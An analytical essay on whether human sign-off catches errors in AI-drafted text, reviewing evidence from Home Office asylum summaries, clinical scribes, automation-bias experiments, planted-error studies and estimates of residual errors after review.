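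Later figures support the same conclusion. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, although they had checked every summary in the pilot. Open Rights Group is a campaign group and argues in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the tools could be unlawful.

Of the 203 summaries that specialists checked, 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. This is more than twice the share that specialists removed in the pilot. The Home Office hasn't published the form that the checkers used, so a "fail" in 2026 may not mean the same as "inaccurate" did in 2024. The department has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny.

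If something like a fifth of summaries are faulty, the caseworker's own reading matters much more than it did in the pilot. Yet the tool saves 23 minutes by cutting the time caseworkers spend reviewing transcripts. They may read just as carefully in 49 minutes because they know from the summary what to expect, and several described it as a refresher. But they may also be reading less. The pilot recorded how long they took but did not measure how much of the transcript they read.

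### An older result from dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues write in their 2026 review of ambient scribes that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People still cite this older result as evidence for human review. Neither Caddy's trial nor the asylum pilots counted the errors in drafts both before and after review.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which covers 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health organisations. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made an accurate transcript of each note from the recording and compared every version with it.

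The share of notes with at least one error that could affect the patient's care was 63.6% for the raw text, 14.7% after the transcriptionist's edit and 7.8% after the doctor's signature. The transcriptionists removed most of these errors, cutting the total by 91%, from 468 to 41. The doctors then cut it by about half, to 21.

Transcriptionists don't usually check an ambient scribe's notes, so the doctors' stage is the closer comparison. It's still inexact, because the doctors saw only the errors a transcriptionist had already missed, which were probably harder than average to spot. But some doctors seem to have barely looked at the notes. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out so the doctor can fill them in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three of those, the missing word was clinically significant.

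The errors were also different from those of a language model. The raw notes averaged about 38 errors each, many of them plainly absurd. The software wrote "cereal" for "serial", and turned an instruction to follow up in three to five days into "neck veins are evaluated". Anyone reading such a note would know it needed work. A language model writes grammatical sentences that fit the subject, and O'Kane and colleagues warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft.

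Reviewers of dictated notes also had a clear standard to check against, because the doctor had already chosen every word. A language model selects what to include in a note, so the reviewer has to check whether it included the right information as well as whether that information is accurate.

One of the old errors looks similar to those in AI drafts, though. A doctor dictated an instruction for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", but the sentence still read well, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor corrected it.

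### How good is unaided work?

Defenders of human review are right that records written by staff without AI also contain errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which staff omitted from the written record 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed and 20.8% of the interventions. An AI scribe that misses some things could still produce a fuller record than a busy nurse.

*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests testing this with a method from medicine, the non-inferiority trial. Researchers first decide how much worse than the existing process a new one could acceptably be, then test whether it stays within that margin. If it does, and is ten times quicker, it may be worth adopting. But they have to measure the existing process too, and i.AI admits that quality and efficiency "are not generally well-measured in the public sector".

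In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven GPs invent 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. For each record, GPT-4 and a GP who hadn't written it each wrote a summary of about 100 words for a doctor to read before seeing the patient. Three other GPs from the group then rated both summaries without being told who had written which.

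The GPs' summaries scored slightly higher overall than GPT-4's, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Raters thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important, but much more likely to include unimportant details. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the human ones. Only one was labelled a hallucination. GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's medicine because their diabetes control was worsening, when the actual reason was that the patient tolerated the starting dose.

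This is decent evidence that an AI summary can be about as accurate as a doctor's, at least for short, tidy records, but real records are longer and messier. The raters also guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have affected the scores. Like Caddy's supervisors, they could count only the errors they noticed.

The study didn't include a review step, so it can't show that a GP checking GPT-4's summary would do better than either alone. The GPs spent a median of just over seven minutes reading the record before writing a summary, while GPT-4 produced its version in 16 seconds. The time saving is attractive when a standard appointment lasts ten minutes, but to get all of it, a GP would have to approve the summary without reading the record.

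## The case that sign-off is asked to do too much

A GP who approves an AI summary without reading the record leaves the same signature as one who read every consultation. Critics of sign-off start from that problem, and their argument has four steps:

1. Policy treats an AI draft as harmless until someone signs it.
2. A signature is worth only as much as the check behind it.
3. Nobody has defined that check, set aside time for it or measured how well it works.
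4. Sign-off therefore makes reviewers responsible for errors without giving them the means to find them.

Almost everyone agrees that a signature's value depends on the check behind it. They disagree about whether that check is really so undefined, and whether better working conditions would fix the problem.

### The "drafting fiction" in official guidance

Atiku's analysis of 74 English-language documents is the fullest evidence on what official bodies ask for. Atiku found the documents by searching Google for PDFs, looking through the websites of regulators and health systems, and following references. The search ended on 10 May 2026, when nothing new was turning up. Atiku kept 38 of the first 100 candidates and rejected the rest because they were not formal documents from an official body. Later searches added 39, mainly on privacy, professional accountability, medical devices and government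 AI. Removing two duplicates and a French document left 74.

Only 13 of these documents are directly about AI scribes or AI-written clinical notes. The other 61 cover related subjects, including medical device software (21) and general AI policy, procurement and health strategy (32). Atiku used these 61 to interpret the rules that might apply to a scribe, but did not count them as guidance on scribes.

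Atiku read every document in full and coded passages under 17 topics, such as verification, training and incident reporting. The first pass produced 714 labels, each recording that a document dealt with one of the topics. Atiku then rechecked the labels against the final definitions and removed 344, some because only a heading or a keyword had matched. Nobody else coded the documents, which is a weakness, but Atiku published a supporting quotation for each of the remaining 370 labels.

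"Drafting fiction" is Atiku's own term for a pattern across the documents, which treat AI text as provisional until a clinician approves it. The term doesn't accuse anyone of lying, because "fiction" is meant as in "legal fiction", a convention that lets an institution treat something as settled so that it can allocate responsibility.

Different bodies use sign-off for different purposes. The Royal Devon hospital trust reassures patients in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review the notes". Manitoba's health authority wants AI-generated notes to carry a label naming the scribe, so that auditors can trace them. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians that they must confirm a note is "true, accurate, and complete". New Zealand's medical council warns doctors that they cannot transfer their registration to an AI system. The promise to patients and the warning to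 doctors about liability both depend on the same few minutes of checking at the end of a consultation.

Atiku found far less about those few minutes. The professional standards don't specify whether a clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's confirmation. It is mostly unclear what evidence of the review should remain, or when a clinician can reasonably decide that a draft is too unreliable to save. The scribe guidance rarely explains when an invented or missing statement should become a reportable incident. Training is expected, but there is no standard for judging whether someone has learned to check well.

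The task also changes over time. An NHS testing centre in south-west England found that every scribe it tested made errors in its summaries, and that accuracy varied as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned a product's typical mistakes could be looking for the wrong ones after an update.

The safer conclusion is that official bodies have mostly left others to define the check, not that nobody has defined it. Atiku chose the documents for their relevance, so the counts don't represent all guidance worldwide. The rule about official bodies also excluded 13 documents from membership organisations, including the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, where a working doctor might well look for practical advice on checking a note. A hospital could also have a good routine that appears in no public document. NHS England does at least ask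 for enough time for a meaningful review.

### Green's argument: oversight as cover for a bad tool

The same worry about government algorithms predates AI drafting. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all other relevant information.

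Green argues that most research finds people are bad at checking advice from software. They accept wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations of how the software reached its answer can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green's more original point is that promising human review eases officials' worries about a tool's mistakes without improving the tool. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew the scores could be wrong, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that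 if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

When something goes wrong, the person nearest the decision tends to take the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief later blamed the arrest on "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose and sold the system were more responsible than the people who used it.

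NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez also writes that clinicians might be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

The most important reply to Green is that the paper is mostly about scores and predictions, not drafts. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year, but a benefits reviewer can look up this year's income limit. Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one doesn't hold for a misquoted dose, which takes seconds to check once the reviewer has found the right line in the source. It holds better for omissions, because finding what a summary left out can take as much reading as writing the summary.

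Some of the research is more favorable to human review. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion, but calls the possible improvement "an open empirical question".

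The point about accountability is harder to answer. Even if reviewers caught every error, that wouldn't show whether the agency should have bought the tool, and a promise of careful review makes that question easier to avoid.

### The legal challenge to the asylum tools

Green's argument also applies to AI drafts from the Home Office's asylum tools. The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned three barristers to examine the tools and published their opinion as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026).

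The barristers start from the legal rule that a caseworker must take every material fact into account. If caseworkers have to read the whole transcript to check a summary, the barristers argue, "it is difficult to conceive how any efficiencies would be realised". If they don't read the whole transcript, the summary replaces some of the evidence, and a decision could rest on an error or miss a fact that should have changed the result. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent, since there would otherwise be little point in having them.

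This argument is strong but slightly oversimplified. Caseworkers may still read the whole transcript after seeing a summary, only faster. The opinion also wrongly assumes that the policy search tool gave no references.

Its criticism of the interview summaries doesn't depend on that assumption. The applicant knows better than anyone what they said, but doesn't see the summary before the decision, so can't correct it. The barristers think it is likely to be unlawful not to tell applicants about the AI or show them its output. They also ask why the tool has to write new text. An index could point the caseworker to the paragraphs where an applicant describes being tortured, for instance, and the caseworker would then read the applicant's own words.

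The government's answer, which Norris gave Parliament in April 2026, is that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Five weeks later, a briefing by Open Rights Group and the London university SOAS seemed to contradict this: "Caseworkers are not required to verify AI outputs against the original source material."

Both statements could be true. A caseworker could read the whole transcript, later work from the summary and never compare the two. Caseworkers can be required to read everything without being told to check an AI draft for invented or missing statements. The Home Office could settle much of this by publishing its operating procedure for caseworkers, which the briefing lists among the missing documents. The briefing also says that when MPs asked about training, the minister pointed to a general course called "AI for all".

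Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors". That period ended before either tool was fully rolled out, so defenders of the tools can fairly reply that the old process was also unreliable. But the figure also weakens the case for sign-off, because the caseworkers expected to catch bad summaries work in the same system that produced those errors.

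### How a wrong suggestion changes what people see

More time and clearer instructions might not be enough, because of automation bias. Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of its size comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the AI seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

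| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even with the source open in front of them, these radiologists gave mostly wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right.

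The figures shouldn't be applied to reviewers of text. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems used in clinics, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Rating a mammogram also takes judgement. If a letter gives a dose of 2.5 mg and the draft has 5 mg, a reviewer who compares the two is much less likely to accept the wrong answer. The experiment is more relevant to the parts of review that need judgement, such as deciding whether a summary is fair or whether a missing symptom matters.

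Another study that Sánchez describes is more relevant to omissions. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors. But it compared the readers with themselves working unaided, so the loss of helpful advice can't explain the drop.

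Newer experiments have used written material. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Atman, Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the scan and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates they saw were wrong. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For those in their last two years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

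The senior trainees held steady, unlike the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, perhaps because the evidence was in words and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so anyone who knew the subject could see the contradiction. The seniors gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while the juniors gave them 3. An AI draft with one wrong date contains no such obvious contradiction.

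*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of language-model advice with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers put serious errors into the advice available to half the doctors on three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for doctors who got error-free advice, according to a newsletter by Patel. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from bad advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising the other group's scores.

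Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether software could distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The software did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the study planted no errors, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

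In an experiment cited by Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A supervisor checking a trainee's draft may face much the same problem, so automation bias is a reason to prefer human drafts only if they contain fewer errors or errors that are easier to spot.

### Resourcing the check instead of dropping it

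Supporters of the check can accept most of this evidence and conclude that organisations should invest in human review. Atiku largely agrees, and explicitly rejects taking verification away from clinicians. Atiku wants guidance to specify what a clinician should compare the draft with, and employers to budget for review time and create a reporting category for AI documentation errors. The barristers make similar proposals for the asylum tools. They want a clear instruction that caseworkers can't rely on the output alone, software that makes caseworkers view the source material, and an audit trail of each step.

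Some evidence suggests that the check can improve. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the advice contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice from three other language models. They scored significantly higher than doctors who saw only the advice.

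Extra checking uses up the time the tool saves. The asylum summaries saved an average of 23 minutes a case, so ten more minutes of checking would cut the saving to 13 minutes, and 23 more would eliminate it. A department that bought the tool to clear a backlog has an obvious reason to keep extra checking well below 23 minutes. The reply is strongest where checking is quick, for instance when each sentence links to the exact passage behind it, and weakest where the reviewer has to read everything again.

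It also doesn't answer every critic. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools immediately. Green would ban some uses of algorithms, such as facial recognition by the police, however well people oversaw them. For other uses, Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to test whether people can oversee it, ideally first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would have to publish the results and get the public or an elected body to approve them. It would then keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

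Supporters of review have little reason to object, since a check that works should pass the test. The Home Office's pilot of interview summaries would not have met the standard, because it did not test whether caseworkers could catch a faulty summary.

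## How many errors reviewers catch when the errors are known

Testing whether caseworkers can catch faulty summaries requires knowing which summaries are faulty. Counting the drafts that reviewers change isn't enough, because the count leaves out the errors they missed, as Caddy's approval rate does, and includes changes of tone and taste along with corrections.

Much of the research on AI-drafted replies to patients measures how much clinicians change the drafts, not whether they catch errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such replies from 2023 to 2025. Common measures were edit distance (how much of the text the clinician changed) and message length. In live pilots, clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it, but these edits do not show that they caught the errors. A doctor could make the greeting warmer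 and cut three sentences while leaving a wrong dose in the message.

Specialists who recheck approved drafts miss errors too, so a recheck gives only a minimum count of the errors that remain. A planted-error study avoids this problem because the researchers know the total. Its drawbacks are that the researchers choose which errors to plant and how many, and that the reviewers know no real patient or claimant will suffer if they miss one.

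### Twenty doctors and four bad replies

The planted-error study closest to everyday work with AI drafts is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's clinician summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor worked through 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending".

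Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

- The name of a medicine had a typing error.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's illness as a stomach bug, although the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days without treatment.

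Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to adequately correct each of these errors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. That gives a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Only five doctors picked up the child's ketoacidosis. On average, doctors missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged. At least 13 failed to correct each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the reply without correcting the error. A study that counted edits would have recorded these doctors as active reviewers.

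Of the 20 doctors, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload. Fewer thought the drafts were accurate (70%) or safe to use (75%). But 19 of the doctors had just sent at least one reply with an error in it, including at least 14 of the 15 who rated the drafts as safe. A reviewer's confidence in a tool is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer is catching its errors.

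*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors caught omissions, such as a missing warning, at roughly the same rate as plain factual errors, such as a misspelt medicine. They caught about a quarter to a third of each. This is a weak basis for a general rule because the study had only four errors and a small number of doctors. If five out of 20 doctors catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 11% to 47%.

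Doctors in practice could also miss more or fewer errors than they did in the simulation. They know things about their own patients that no invented message contains, and have more reason to care, so they might catch more. But they also have other patients waiting, so they might catch fewer. Every doctor in the study saw an AI draft, so nobody knows how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply from scratch. Still, these were experienced doctors doing a familiar task, and most of them missed each error.

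### Other tests, and much better scores

Several other studies have higher figures. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024) describes a collection of 3,848 clinical texts for testing whether software can detect medical errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or the wrong drug. Two doctors also took the test, and both did better than the language models of the time. Fox and colleagues report that, on one part of the collection, one doctor correctly judged whether a text contained an error for 81% of the texts and the other for 69%.

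In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 radiologists in China. They took 100 real emergency reports and planted 64 errors in half of them. Some errors were missing words, such as "no" dropped from "no fracture". Others were wrong words, misspellings, confusions of left and right, or mistakes in dates and units. Residents caught a little over half of the errors, and more experienced radiologists caught 69% to 94%.

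Fox and colleagues report that the 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, averaging 61.8%. The paper's abstract also gives residents' scores of 25% and 50% for "critical omissions". The 25% score can't come from the same set of errors, because every radiologist caught at least 42%, so these scores may refer to a more serious subset.

An earlier experiment by Gertz and colleagues used a similar design with 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the planted errors and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review. But Shen and colleagues also cite a study of head scan reports in which human readers caught only 33% to 69% of factual errors.

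Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, gave reviewers more help by letting them compare each draft with the correct report. An AI model rewrote 100 CT reports in three versions each, with up to seven planted errors per version. Two radiologists then checked each version without knowing what the model had changed. On average, they logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the model had planted. The researchers did not match logged errors to planted ones, so some logged errors may not have been planted.

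The last comparison used no planted errors. Bergman and colleagues, who all have ties to the maker of the scribe they tested, posted a preprint in August 2026 covering 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working without software help found an error in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found an error in 24.4% of the same notes. Both figures come from Fox and colleagues' account.

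| Study | Reviewers and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors edit and "send" AI-drafted replies | Misspelt medicine, stale guidance, two missed emergencies | 25–35% caught, depending on the error |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors decide whether a clinical text contains an error | Wrong diagnosis, management, treatment, drug or organism | 81% and 69% of decisions correct |
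| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists proofread 100 reports | Missing or wrong words, spelling, left and right, dates and units | Residents 52–53% caught, others 69–94%; omissions 42–92% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiologists proofread 200 reports | Much the same | 80.0–89.3% caught |
| Corbière and colleagues | 4 radiologists compare 300 altered CT reports with the correct ones | Errors meant to be clinically significant | Logged 70–84% as many errors as the model planted |
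| Bergman and colleagues | Clinicians judge a scribe's notes | Whatever the scribe got wrong | Error found in 6.2% of notes, against 24.4% by software |

An average of the last column, around 60%, would be meaningless as a catch rate, partly because the rows don't all contain catch rates. The two doctors' scores in the first proofreading test are accuracies, which also count correct notes that the doctor passed. Suppose half of 100 notes contain an error. A doctor who finds 31 of the 50 errors and passes every correct note makes 81 right decisions, and so does a doctor who finds all 50 errors but wrongly flags 19 correct notes. Both have an accuracy of 0.81, but their catch rates are 62% and 100%.

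Bergman's figures are even harder to convert into a catch rate. Dividing 6.2 by 24.4 gives about 25%, which is close to Biro's result, but it would be a catch rate only if the software found every real error, raised no false alarms, and flagged every note that the clinicians flagged. Nobody has shown any of these things. In another study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance (an agreement score of 0.24, where 1 is perfect).

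The tasks differ too. A radiologist can find "left" in one paragraph and "right" in the next without checking another source, and a proofreader who knows that errors are there will look for them. Biro's doctors were answering patients. They could catch the ketoacidosis error only if they thought about what might be wrong with the child and noticed that the reply didn't address it. They also had to know the new vaccine advice, or look it up, to see that the reply's advice was old.

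Studies also differ in what counts as an error and what counts as catching one. In Corbière's study, the AI model was instructed to insert only clinically significant errors, but the radiologists judged just 29% of the errors they logged to be significant. Biro's team used a stricter standard than a proofreading test, counting an error as missed if a doctor felt uneasy about a reply but didn't fix it properly.

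The most relevant planning figure for an office is Biro's catch rate of about a third, because the reviewers were handling AI drafts as part of a normal task. Half is a reasonable guess for reviewers who have the source open, since clinicians in one such study (CARE) found 50.4% of omissions. Senior radiologists catch nine-tenths of errors when they know they are looking for them and the evidence is on the same page. None of these tests used notes from an ambient scribe, so all three figures are guesses for a clinic that uses one.

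### How often a scribe's note is wrong

The number of bad notes that reach the record also depends on how many the scribe produces. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to count them for three unnamed commercial scribes. They ran the same 142 consultations through all three products, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 notes, because one product writes two notes per consultation. The consultations were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote.

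They used language models to do the counting:

1. A model searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches looked for a particular kind of mistake and the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discarded those it thought unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each remaining claim. They had instructions to reject it if they could defend the note at all.
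4. A third model settled disagreements.

Of the 5,898 claims, 618 survived. They fell in 177 of the 565 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure.

Some of these errors could harm patients. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Another note recorded ibuprofen as nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

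Doctors checked a small sample. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 verified failures without knowing which claims the models had accepted, and a clinician from outside the project upheld 12 of 12. But both doctors also judged all 13 of the rejected claims they saw to be errors. The models may have been too strict, or doctors may tend to agree when they are shown a possible error. The samples were too small to tell.

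The result depends heavily on that strictness. The researchers reviewed the same candidate errors in 115 of the notes under different standards. The full panel flagged 27.8% of these notes. The more lenient of the two models, used alone with the same strict instruction, flagged 54.8%. When the stricter model was told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before filing, even a minor or arguable one, it flagged 96.5%.

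The strict count is more useful for estimating how many patients a bad note might harm. But under sign-off guidance, clinicians should correct mistakes before filing, not only dangerous ones, so by that standard nearly every note in the sample needed some correction.

The 31.3% figure may be too high for a normal clinic. None of the products had access to a patient record, so they lacked the name, sex and other details that some clinics' systems would supply. One product called a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because the patient's name was inaudible. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied with the consultations used, and was 43.4% for the UK recordings but 13.5% for one set of invented scenarios.

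The count could also be too low, because it leaves out any error that none of the twelve searches proposed. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified failures, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits by people, and language models are known to be poor at noticing what a note leaves out. If the scribes' omissions are as common as in those audits, the census has missed many of the errors that are hardest for a reviewer to catch.

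The authors also have a commercial interest. They work for Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI output, and an alarming error rate is good for that business. But they used none of their commercial products for the counting, and they published their instructions to the models and the transcript evidence for every verified failure. The scribes' terms of service prevented them from publishing the notes, so an outsider can repeat the method on new notes but can't fully recheck the original ones.

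The census doesn't compare the scribes with doctors either, but Fox and colleagues mention an evaluation by another scribe company that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits.

### What is left in 1,000 notes

With an error rate and a catch rate, the formula for the residual error rate gives a rough idea of how many wrong notes get through. Take 1,000 notes, assume that 31.3% are faulty, and suppose that reviewers catch a third of the errors:

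1,000 × 0.313 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 209 notes still wrong after sign-off.

If reviewers catch half, 157 are still wrong, and if they catch nine-tenths, 31 are. The table repeats the calculation for the other error rates, two of which come from the smaller sample of 115 notes.

| Standard for counting a note as faulty | Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Still wrong if reviewers catch 1/3 | Catch 1/2 | Catch 9/10 |
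|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict panel, without invented identities and dates | 248 | 165 | 124 | 25 |
| Strict panel | 313 | 209 | 157 | 31 |
| More lenient model, strict instruction | 548 | 365 | 274 | 55 |
| Anything worth correcting before filing | 965 | 643 | 483 | 97 |

The bottom row needs careful reading because a doctor who catches a third of serious errors may catch a different share of misplaced sentences, and many of those 643 notes would not harm anyone.

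Even so, the catch rate matters a great deal. By the strict count, 313 of every 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a clinic whose reviewers catch nine-tenths of errors would file 31 faulty notes. If its reviewers caught only a third, the scribe could produce only about 47 faulty drafts per 1,000 for the clinic to get the same result.

These figures assume one error in each faulty note, so they understate how many notes are still wrong after review. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 618 findings represent about 265 separate errors, because different searches often found the same one. That is about one and a half errors for each of the 177 notes. Suppose half of the faulty notes have one error and half have two, and that a reviewer's chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether they catch the other. If reviewers catch a third of errors, 243 notes per 1,000 are still wrong, not 209. If they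 catch nine-tenths, the number rises from 31 to 45. More notes would stay wrong if reviewers relaxed after finding one mistake, and fewer would if finding one made them read the rest more closely.

A better calculation would use the catch rate for these particular errors. Fox and colleagues suggest measuring it by giving clinicians the notes from the census, having them review the notes at a realistic speed, and counting the verified failures they find.

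### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. AI drafts are likely to improve, and as errors become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them. The calculation above doesn't account for this drawback.

The best-known demonstration is *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also decided more quickly that a picture contained none. After many pictures without a tool, it feels reasonable to stop searching early.

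Experts also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer. They knew the later session was a test, which may explain part of the improvement. Reviewers in planted-error studies also know they are being tested, so those studies may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work.

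Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with AI drafts, where a reviewer reads sentences instead of searching an image, but Biro's team suspected a similar effect. Most of their drafts were fine, and they thought this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", meaning the doctors' attention slipped. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator worried that clinicians check a scribe product less once it has proved reliable.

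The published catch rates are consistent with this. Half of Shen's reports contained errors, compared with four of Biro's 18 drafts, and Shen's radiologists caught a far larger share of the errors. But the tasks were so different that prevalence may explain little of the gap.

If the effect does carry over to text, better drafts would still help, just by less than one would hope. Wolfe's miss rates show why:

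| Pictures with a target, per 1,000 | Miss rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

Targets are 50 times rarer in the bottom row than in the top row, but the number missed falls only about twelvefold. Better drafts would bring no benefit only if the miss rate doubled every time the number of errors halved, and in this experiment it rose much more slowly. The prevalence effect is therefore a weak argument against improving the model, though it gives more reason to doubt that reviewers will keep performing as they did when the drafts were bad.

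It also means that a catch rate measured during a pilot goes out of date. A clinic may find that its reviewers do well on test notes of which a third are faulty, then switch to a scribe with errors in one note in 50 and never test them again. The reviewers might now be catching a much smaller share of the errors, but the clinic could not tell from its routine figures, because a better scribe would also lead to fewer corrections.

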